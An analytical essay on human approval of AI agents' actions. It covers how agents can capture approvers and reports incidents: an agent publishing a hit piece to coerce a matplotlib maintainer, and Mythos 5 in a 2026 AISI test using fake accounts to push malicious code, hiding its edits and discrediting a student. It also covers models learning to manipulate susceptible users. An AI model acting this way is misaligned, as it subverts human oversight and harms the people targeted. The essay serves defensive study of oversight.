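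The test needs several changes. It wrongly counts a manager as captured if she approves every request without reading it, even though no AI has done anything to her. So capture must also require that she would have refused the worse deletion if someone had described it to her plainly and nobody had pressured her.

An agent that lies freely to the manager can still pass the test if it lies only about deletions it has already found to be harmless. It wouldn't propose a harmful deletion, so she approves only harmless ones, but this is entirely due to the agent's screening and not to her judgment. Anyone applying the test should therefore suppose that the deletion is worse and that the agent pursues it just as hard.

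Shifted preferences are the hardest case. The manager is still discriminating by her present standards, since she would refuse to delete anything she now cares about. One could judge her answer by the standards she held before the agent influenced her, but that would also count honest teaching as capture. For example, an agent might explain that data protection law forbids keeping customer records indefinitely, and she would then approve deletions she once refused.

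These two cases differ in whether the influence depended on being right. Honest persuasion leaves the person able to discover that the persuader is mistaken. If the agent had been wrong about the law, she could have looked it up or asked a lawyer, and the explanation would have failed. Six months of praise for free space would have worked equally well in a company that needed all its records.

With these repairs, the criterion is that an AI system has captured an approver if both of these are true of some harmful version of the action:

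1. If the system had pursued that version just as hard, she would have approved it.
2. If she had received a plain description of it and no pressure, she would have refused.

"Harmful" means harmful by her own standards, excluding any change to those standards that the system would have caused whether or not it had good reasons.

A thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969 raises an awkward case. Suppose the agent will use its threat only if the manager leans towards refusing. She approves for good reasons of her own, so the threat never comes. Frankfurt argued that someone in this position can be fully responsible for what she does, and it does seem odd to call her answer captured. The criterion still counts it as captured, which is the right result for a gate, because the threat would have stopped her from refusing however bad the deletion was.

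When the agent is her only source, whether it has captured her depends on whether it would have told her the truth even about a deletion it was determined to make. If it would have lied, it has captured her, even though everything it said today was true. She can't find out which is the case, and the company installed the gate to avoid relying on the agent's honesty. Philosophers in the republican tradition make a similar point about a slave who can do as he pleases only while his master stays kind.

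Capture also comes in degrees. A threatened manager might approve a harmful action on an old database but not on the payroll. One measure of the agent's control over her is how harmful an action must be before she refuses it. By this measure, an agent persuasive enough to win any argument has captured everyone it might ask. That is uncomfortable but seems correct, at least as far as the approval gate is concerned, because a "yes" that the agent could have got for any action guarantees nothing about the action it was given for.

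### Telling capture from inattention

The second condition suggests an experiment. A company could slip harmful requests into the manager's queue, with the gate set to block them whatever she answers. Some would carry a plain description that a colleague wrote, and for others the agent would make the case as persuasively as it could. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| Manager | Approves harmful requests described plainly | Approves harmful requests that the agent argues for |
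|---|---|---|
| Attentive, with an honest agent | 20% | 20% |
| Attentive, with a misleading agent | 20% | 80% |
| Inattentive | 85% | 85% |

Only the gap between the columns indicates capture. Anthropic's study of coding approvals measured something like the plain column, because the researchers wrote the commands and no agent argued for them. It shows how often people miss a danger in plain view, but not how they do against an agent trying to hide one.

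The comparison can fail in two ways. A model that suspects it is being tested may argue honestly until the test ends. And a manager whose preferences have shifted will also judge the plain descriptions by her new standards, so both columns rise together and she merely looks careless. To detect the shift, the company would have to compare her answers with those of a colleague who hasn't been working with the agent, or with her own from before the company began using it.

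### When changing her mind pays

Designers can remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward and still leave it with an incentive to tamper with the person's beliefs. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, treat what the user wants as fixed. The agent can corrupt the record of her wishes but not the wishes themselves. Now let the wishes change as well. Write *θ*ₜ for what the manager wants at time *t*, *s*ₜ for the state of the world and *a*ₜ for the agent's action, and suppose that her next wishes come from the distribution

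P(*θ*ₜ₊₁ | *θ*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Because *a*ₜ appears in this expression, the diagram gains a path of arrows from the agent's action through the manager's mind to the reward. The agent can therefore influence its reward with any argument that convinces the manager, sound or not.

Suppose that deleting the database is worth 10 to the manager in saved costs, and that losing the records costs her 30, so that the deletion scores −20 and the agent does better to leave the database alone and score 0. The agent could forge a good rating, or it could talk her into thinking that the records are worth only 2, after which the deletion scores 8. Whether either pays depends on what the agent's reward measures:

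| The reward measures | Forging a rating | Changing her mind |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded rating | Pays | Pays |
| What she wants at the time | Doesn't pay | Pays |
| What she wanted at the start | Doesn't pay | Doesn't pay |

Rewarding the agent for what a person actually wants, and treating her ratings only as evidence of that, is a good defence against forgery. It doesn't prevent the agent from persuading her to want something else, and arguably makes persuasion more attractive because it is the only way left to manipulate the reward. Rewarding the agent for what she wanted at the start removes the incentive to forge or persuade, but it also preserves her mistakes. If she initially wanted some records protected and later learned for herself that they were obsolete, the agent would go on protecting them.

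An agent can also tamper with someone's beliefs by keeping them from changing. If it expects the manager to correct its reward function once she hears about the accountants, it may have a reason to keep her from finding out. Making the agent plan as if the function will never change removes this reason too, but the agent may behave erratically when the function does change.

Another approach is to use the manager's ratings to train only the agent's successor. If an agent spends a month influencing her opinions, the favourable ratings train a fresh copy, and the agent that influenced her gains nothing. However, the agent can then no longer ask a question and learn from the answer immediately. This approach also doesn't prevent flattery in a single answer from earning a good rating, because that rating still trains an agent.

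### Measuring a shift in preferences

Recommender systems raised this problem early. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) proposed estimating, before deployment, how a new recommender would shift users' preferences. They trained a model on records of past behaviour to predict these shifts. They then compared the predictions with a set of "safe shifts", such as how preferences would have moved without the system's interference, and penalised the recommender for leaving that range. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulating users and still held their attention.

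The method needs a baseline and data, and both are harder to get for one manager than for an audience. The baseline is how her opinions would have changed over the six months without the agent, which nobody observed. For data, a recommender can learn from the histories of many users, but the company has only one manager. Somebody would have to try manipulative arguments on people like her to learn how those arguments affect them.

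The choice of baseline is also a moral question that data cannot settle. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of aligned AI behaviour for cases where the AI can change people's preferences. Each definition either permitted influence that seems undesirable or was too cautious to be very useful. The bottom two rows of the table above give a simple example of each fault.

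A cruder test may be enough for a single approver. Every few months, the company could give her the same twenty past requests and ask her to explain any answer that has changed. She has probably learned something if she can give a reason that she could have checked. If she can only say that old records are clutter, it would be worth reading the agent's weekly reports to see whether she got the idea there.

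### Learning whom to manipulate

Training can teach a model to manipulate people even when nobody intends it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, now long out of date, on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. The models reliably learned to get good feedback by harmful means. A booking assistant falsely told users that it had made their reservation. A therapy chatbot told a recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

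The more important result for approval is that the models learned to recognise and manipulate susceptible users, even when these were only 2 per cent of all users, while treating everyone else properly. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no susceptible user, and would then conclude that the model behaves well. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

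The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this kind of feedback rewards but doesn't measure how easily real people give in. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was a much milder case with real users. The same selection could happen at work. If an agent can choose which of several managers to ask and training rewards it for approvals, it will learn to ask those most likely to approve.

### The matplotlib maintainer

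Open-source software offers a natural test of required human input, because anyone may propose a change but only a project's maintainers can accept it. In February 2026 an AI agent proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal, which was clearly the work of an AI. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice.

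In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. Lynch and colleagues likewise call it coercion. The post tried to make him afraid to refuse, without misdescribing the code or changing what he wanted from it.

Shambaugh's refusal stood, and the requirement for human approval held. The agent had no permission to accept its own change, so it could only pressure him. This was unlikely to work because the improvement was trivial and the project lost almost nothing by refusing it. Shambaugh could also respond in public, which someone privately threatened with exposure of a secret can't do without revealing it.

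But the attack came after Shambaugh had refused, so it may mainly affect later decisions. A volunteer who saw what happened to him might approve the next small change to avoid a similar attack. That approval would count as captured even if the agent proposing the change never threatened anybody, though it would be hard to say which system was responsible.

It is less clear how far the agent acted on its own. Its operator later came forward anonymously and described the episode as a social experiment, according to Shambaugh's follow-up to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. This makes little difference to the person whose approval is required, who faces the same pressure whether the agent or its operator thought of applying it.

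### The July 2026 test

A more serious attempt happened by accident during a safety test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well models could break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs by the count in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

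In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It looked up the project's maintainers, then created several fake accounts and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The fake accounts combine two of the failures, because the agent forged opinions and used them to capture the person whose approval it needed.

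The maintainer refused, helped by a warning from Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, that the code was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* adds that the agent then used another fake account to discredit Demir. The requirement held at least partly because the maintainer had a source of information that the agent didn't control, and the agent seems to have treated that source as an obstacle. No project rule required Demir's involvement. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance" instead of a technical barrier.

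During the test, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run with simulated tools. They restarted the model from a summary of its work, just before it submitted the malicious change, and added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still went on with the attack in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

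These replays suggest that a company that tries to guard against capture by asking its agent whether a request is misleading could get a correct answer and still learn very little about what the agent will do. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking he was simulated. For example, it took his use of AI coding tools as a sign that he was an AI himself. Every clearly invalid reason they found supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured it because it helps the model finish tasks, but they had no access to the training.

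Other models behaved similarly, though mostly less often. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32, Opus 4.8 in 8, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7, Opus 5 in 1 and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports a similar contrast in Anthropic's own replays, where Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent.

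The low figures for the newest Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret. Those models suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, which may be why they held back. GPT-6 Astra's high figure is doubtful because in 89 per cent of runs it stated that its tools were returning made-up results, which may have made it more willing to attack. The reasons models gave for stopping may be more informative than the rates. Opus 5 and its successors mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might not keep its perfect score against an easier target.

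### The approver as a target

Each agent targeted a maintainer because it couldn't reach its goal without him, apparently not out of hostility. An agent that has run out of technical options can still try to get what it needs through people. AISI concludes that Mythos 5 was trying to complete its assigned task and that the task's difficulty contributed to its behavior. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, but the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

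Every measure that makes a gate harder to forge has the drawback of making the person who approves more of a target. If the agent can't forge the manager's signature, bypass the gate or reuse an old approval, it can only get through by influencing her. The more her approval unlocks, the more reason the agent has to try.

Two refusals are not much evidence that people can resist such attempts. The public knows about these two because somebody noticed them. A successful capture would leave an ordinary approval from the right person, and nobody would have a reason to review it unless the harm came to light later. AISI is rechecking its earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

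Adding approvers can help or hurt, depending on how many of them must approve. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of capturing any one manager, and its attempts are independent. If it needs approval from only one of five managers, it has a 41 per cent chance of capturing at least one. If it needs all five, the chance is one in 100,000. In practice the attempts won't be independent, because a false description that fools one manager will probably fool her colleagues too, particularly if they all read the same request.

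Keeping the agent uncertain about who will decide may be more useful. Mythos 5 could look up the maintainers because the project listed them, and an agent can spend six months on a manager's preferences only if it knows that she will be the one to answer. If the company picked one of twenty managers at random after the agent had submitted its request, that work would have a 5 per cent chance of mattering. The drawback is that the chosen manager may never have heard of the accountants.

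## Keeping human reviewers attentive and able to refuse

If a manager approves a deletion without thinking about it, her approval can be worthless even though nobody forged it or pressured her into giving it. Railways dealt with a similar problem long before AI agents existed, when they needed to know whether a train's driver was still in control.

### The dead-man's pedal

A dead-man's pedal is meant to stop a train if its driver collapses. On Sydney's Tangara trains, the driver kept the pedal in a middle position with one or both feet, and too much or too little pressure cut the power and applied the emergency brakes. Drivers who preferred to use their hands could use a twist handle instead.

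On 31 January 2003 a Tangara train overturned on a curve near Waterfall station at about 117 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall* concluded that the driver had very probably become incapacitated, possibly by a heart problem, and that the weight of his legs had probably held the deadman pedal in place. He weighed about 118 kg, and in the investigators' tests the weight of a slumped driver over 110 kg could hold the pedal down.

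On the trains measured, pressing the pedal into position took 84 to 96 newtons of force, but holding it there took only 39 to 54. A standing permission has the same weakness, because it takes a decision to grant but no effort to keep in force.

The railway had known about the pedal's flaw since 1988, when an instructor reported that the weight of his legs could hold it in place. Some drivers also defeated it by wedging a flagstick between the pedal and the desk. Investigators found matching wear marks in all 29 of the other cars they sampled at random, although they had no evidence that the driver at Waterfall had ever wedged the pedal. Yet the railway set its medical standards for drivers as if the pedal were infallible. A company makes the same mistake if it stops keeping backups because a manager approves every deletion.

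Many railways have added vigilance devices, which require a new response from the driver at intervals. A typical device shows a light, then sounds an alarm, and finally applies the brakes if the driver still has not responded. More advanced devices also take account of the train's speed and whether the driver is performing ordinary driving tasks. At Waterfall, the train crashed about 70 seconds after full power was applied, and a study for the inquiry concluded that an advanced device would have prevented the crash. But a train can get into danger before even the shortest warning cycle ends, so the investigators did not consider vigilance devices a complete substitute for the pedal.

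The pedal showed only that something was pressing on it with the right force. A vigilance device shows that the driver can still respond, but he may do so without watching the track. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) also cautioned that such devices may work less well on busy city lines, where drivers already have a lot to do.

An approval prompt is more like a vigilance device than a pedal, because each request needs a new click. A reviewer can still learn to click automatically, so her response shows that she has read a request only if it depends on what the request contains. For example, the gate could accept the manager's approval only after she names the last team that used the database.

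### Why reviewers miss rare problems

Even people who are looking for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that the share of targets people missed in an artificial baggage-screening task was about four times as high when 1 per cent of the images contained a target as when half did.

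Experts at work also seem to miss more when what they're looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer and 50 that didn't into the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread these over nine months, so that only about 1 per cent of all the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 per cent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed at work, so those seven weren't especially hard to see.

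The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, so the cause is somewhat uncertain. But radiologists did worse with the apparently real patients, even though one would expect them to try harder.

When targets are rare, people tend to stop looking sooner and to want more evidence before they report one. Their minds also wander, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) consider the main reason for the misses in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. The frequency of each kind of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A manager who often sees risky requests could therefore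 still miss one of a rare kind.

Approving a command differs somewhat from a visual search because the manager reads a few lines instead of scanning a cluttered image. She also seldom learns straight away whether she was right, and Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found that rarity reliably increased misses only when people received feedback after each trial. But radiologists don't get immediate feedback on most of their work either. The low catch rate of Anthropic's 1,053 testers fits the prevalence effect, but that study didn't vary how often dangerous commands appeared.

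### Planting test requests

Many airports add fake threats to the images their screeners inspect. A threat image projection system inserts a stored X-ray of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then displays a message saying it was a test. This makes threats seem more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. It also measures their performance. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test if they catch too few of the planted images.

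Screeners caught 88 per cent of the planted images at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. By contrast, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 95 per cent among baggage screeners. The 88 per cent figure may overstate how well the airport's screeners would do against real threats, because 34 per cent of the planted images looked wrong. In some, a gun seemed to pass through a shoe, or a weapon was somewhere no attacker would hide it. Screeners can learn to spot these flaws instead of weapons. Planted requests sent to the manager would therefore need to look like the agent's real ones, which probably means having the agent, or a copy of it, write them.

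Planted tests can improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10 per cent of the displays. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added displays that always contained one. In a later experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the planted displays contained it. Eye tracking showed that the tests drew people's eyes towards shapes like the planted ones without making them inspect more of the display. So a company that plants only harmful deletions should not expect its managers to get better at noticing leaked passwords.

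Testing reviewers with planted targets may also make them readier to report a target without making them better at telling targets from other things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two ways of using the same amount of readers' time in a laboratory version of cancer screening. In one, two people independently read every image, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read every image along with many planted targets, and reviewers checked the images that person flagged. With the more realistic images, the planted targets made people find more real targets but also raise more false alarms, and overall accuracy was about the same.

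That tradeoff may still be worthwhile for an approval gate, because one harmful deletion in the database example was as bad as 100 wrong refusals.

Raising the share of harmful requests takes many planted tests. If 10 of the manager's 10,000 monthly requests are harmful, the company would have to plant about 516 more harmful ones to bring the share to 5 per cent, and 9,980 to bring it to half, which would nearly double her work. Measuring her performance takes far fewer tests, though small samples can mislead. If she catches 15 of 20 planted requests, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 per cent. In the earlier example, asking her was better than leaving the databases alone only if she caught more than about 68 per cent of harmful requests, so 20 tests wouldn't settle whether she catches enough.

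Anthropic's replaced commands were planted tests for people working with an AI agent, but the researchers used them to measure attention, not to improve it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend regularly planting errors for people who oversee agents and giving those who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. They don't test the idea, and they warn that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance that employers could use for other purposes.

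### Fewer decisions, with better information

A company can also make harmful requests a larger share of what the manager reviews by sending her fewer safe ones. If she reviewed only the 129 requests in 10,000 that the classifier blocked in the earlier illustration, she would expect to find something wrong and would have time to look into each one. But she would never see the dangerous requests that the classifier let through.

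Another option is to group related actions into one larger decision, which Mitchell and colleagues call batch review. The manager would review a whole clean-up instead of 50 separate commands. Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than single commands, perhaps because they take larger decisions more seriously or because plans give them more to disagree with. But a batch can hide one bad deletion among 49 good ones. Mitchell and colleagues also say that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, so the gate has to hold the agent to the plan they approved.

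Making people wait before they approve has limited benefit. Some misses in simple searches are slips, in which people answer too quickly and know it. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reports that these misses largely disappear if people can correct their answers. But Chen and Howe explain in their review of earlier work that in harder searches, letting people correct their answers or asking them to confirm doesn't solve the problem, and making them search longer doesn't reduce misses. An "Are you sure?" box will therefore catch an accidental click, but it probably won't help a reviewer who has failed to notice what the command does.

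People take longer when they expect to find something. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, participants took an average of 22.8 seconds to report that an image contained no target when planted targets were common, and 13.5 seconds when they were rare. A delay is more useful if the reviewer has something to do during it, such as phoning the accountants.

That phone call gives the manager independent information, which may be her most valuable contribution to a decision. If she knows only what is in the agent's request, she can check whether it makes sense but not whether it is true. The Caper experiments showed how much an approver can benefit from better information when judging an AI agent's commands, but the approver was a language model, so they don't show how much a person would benefit.

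The manager should also form her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before reaching their own, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record a decision first. For the storage agent, the manager could see the database's name, size and recent users, and record whether to keep it, before the screen shows what the agent recommends.

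### Several approvers

If one manager misses 30 per cent of harmful requests, a second might catch most of what she misses. How much the second helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. Suppose that half of the harmful requests are easy, so that each manager misses 10 per cent of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 50 per cent. Each still misses 30 per cent overall, but the hard requests tend to fool both. If every approver has to agree before the gate opens, these are the results:

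| Approvers | Harmful requests approved, all equally hard | Harmful requests approved, half of them hard | Safe requests approved, if each approver refuses 3% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 97% |
| 2 | 9% | 13% | 94% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.3% | 91% |

Evidence is mixed on whether adding a second searcher reduces the prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which it did and another in which it didn't. According to Chen and Howe, the second study showed that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. None of these experiments involved approving an AI agent's actions.

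Approvers are less likely to make the same mistake if they can't see each other's answers and don't all rely on the same description. The company could show one manager the command and the database's access records, and ask another, without mentioning the command, which databases her department needs. If the second manager instead sees that her colleague has already approved, she has reason to assume someone else did the checking.

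A guard at the rear of the Waterfall train could have called the driver, rung a bell or applied the emergency brakes. He had little reason to suspect trouble, because he knew the driver as a careful man and trains often went too fast on that stretch. He realised something was wrong only when the train failed to brake in the usual place, and by then it was too late.

### Refusing without a penalty

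The guard had the authority to stop the train, but it was hard to use. The railway hadn't trained guards to recognise a speeding train or decide what to do about it. Investigators found that drivers' higher standing discouraged some guards from challenging them, even about safety, and that the railway had let punctuality take priority over safety. They couldn't establish how much each factor affected this guard, who was probably also very tired.

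A manager can be in the same position if a refusal holds up a project and her boss judges her by how quickly projects finish. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from accidents and workplace research, not from trials with AI agents.

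Small differences in effort could also sway a reviewer's decisions, for example if approving takes one click but refusing takes a written explanation and a meeting. The company could ask for the same short reason either way and let the agent continue with other work in the meantime. Scoring only one kind of mistake would also distort her decisions. If she has to retrain when she misses dangers planted to test her, but nobody counts her wrong refusals, her safest course is to refuse too much.

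### When "human in the loop" is only a label

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often makes a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. They compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. In their view, the phrase suits a remote-controlled robot, where a person receives information from sensors and sends instructions to motors. Most decision systems don't have such a loop, so the phrase leaves out what the person sees, when they can step in and whether doing so makes any difference.

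Companies can also benefit legally from claiming that a person is involved in a decision, because the decision may then fall outside the European data protection rules on solely automated processing. A proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role.

Mitchell and colleagues make a different criticism, that overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at overseeing it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators out of practice for the rare times they have to take over. A manager who spends a year approving an agent's clean-ups may forget which departments use which databases, which she needs to know to judge the agent's requests. Her approvals could also become training data. If she is tired and approves whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals would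 favour agents that write smooth requests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan she has to keep track of. They seem right about the difficulty, but some of their evidence of lasting harm to people's skills is early or self-reported.

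Relins and Birks (2026) make the most fundamental criticism in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, which studies policing. They accept that human review can work for a narrow tool, such as one that scores how likely two faces are to match, because the tool has a known error rate and the officer adds facts it doesn't have. But if a general-purpose model summarises a case file, an officer can't tell what the summary has left out without reading the file. Thorough review then uses up the time the model was supposed to save, so they call it incoherent to promise both the time saving and the safeguard of human review.

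The argument is strong for summaries and analyses, but it doesn't cover every approval, because checking can be much easier than doing the work. The storage agent may need days of logs to find a database that looks unused, while the manager may need only one phone call to learn that the accountants open it every January. But she would be a poor safeguard if the agent asked her whether its 30-page analysis of the company's storage was correct.

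Wilson and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies, which similarly found that people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, but improved it where the AI wasn't. Review is therefore most likely to work when reviewers are asked a specific question they can answer better than the system can, have time to find the answer, and can refuse without harming themselves.

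Wilson and colleagues advise asking what effect the human has and what evidence shows that effect. A company could answer by reporting the share of realistic planted requests its reviewers catch, the share of safe requests they refuse, and the harm their refusals have prevented.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring and policing. A company's own storage agent would probably not count as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act requires that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to rely too much on the system, and interpret its output. They must also be able to intervene, and to reverse, override or disregard that output.

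As adopted in 2024, the Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and policing, so the current timetable is worth checking before relying on Article 14.

Wilson and colleagues think the law leaves unclear what effective oversight means. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. European airport rules are stricter. They let screeners keep working only if they catch enough planted threats, while Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate for people overseeing an AI system.
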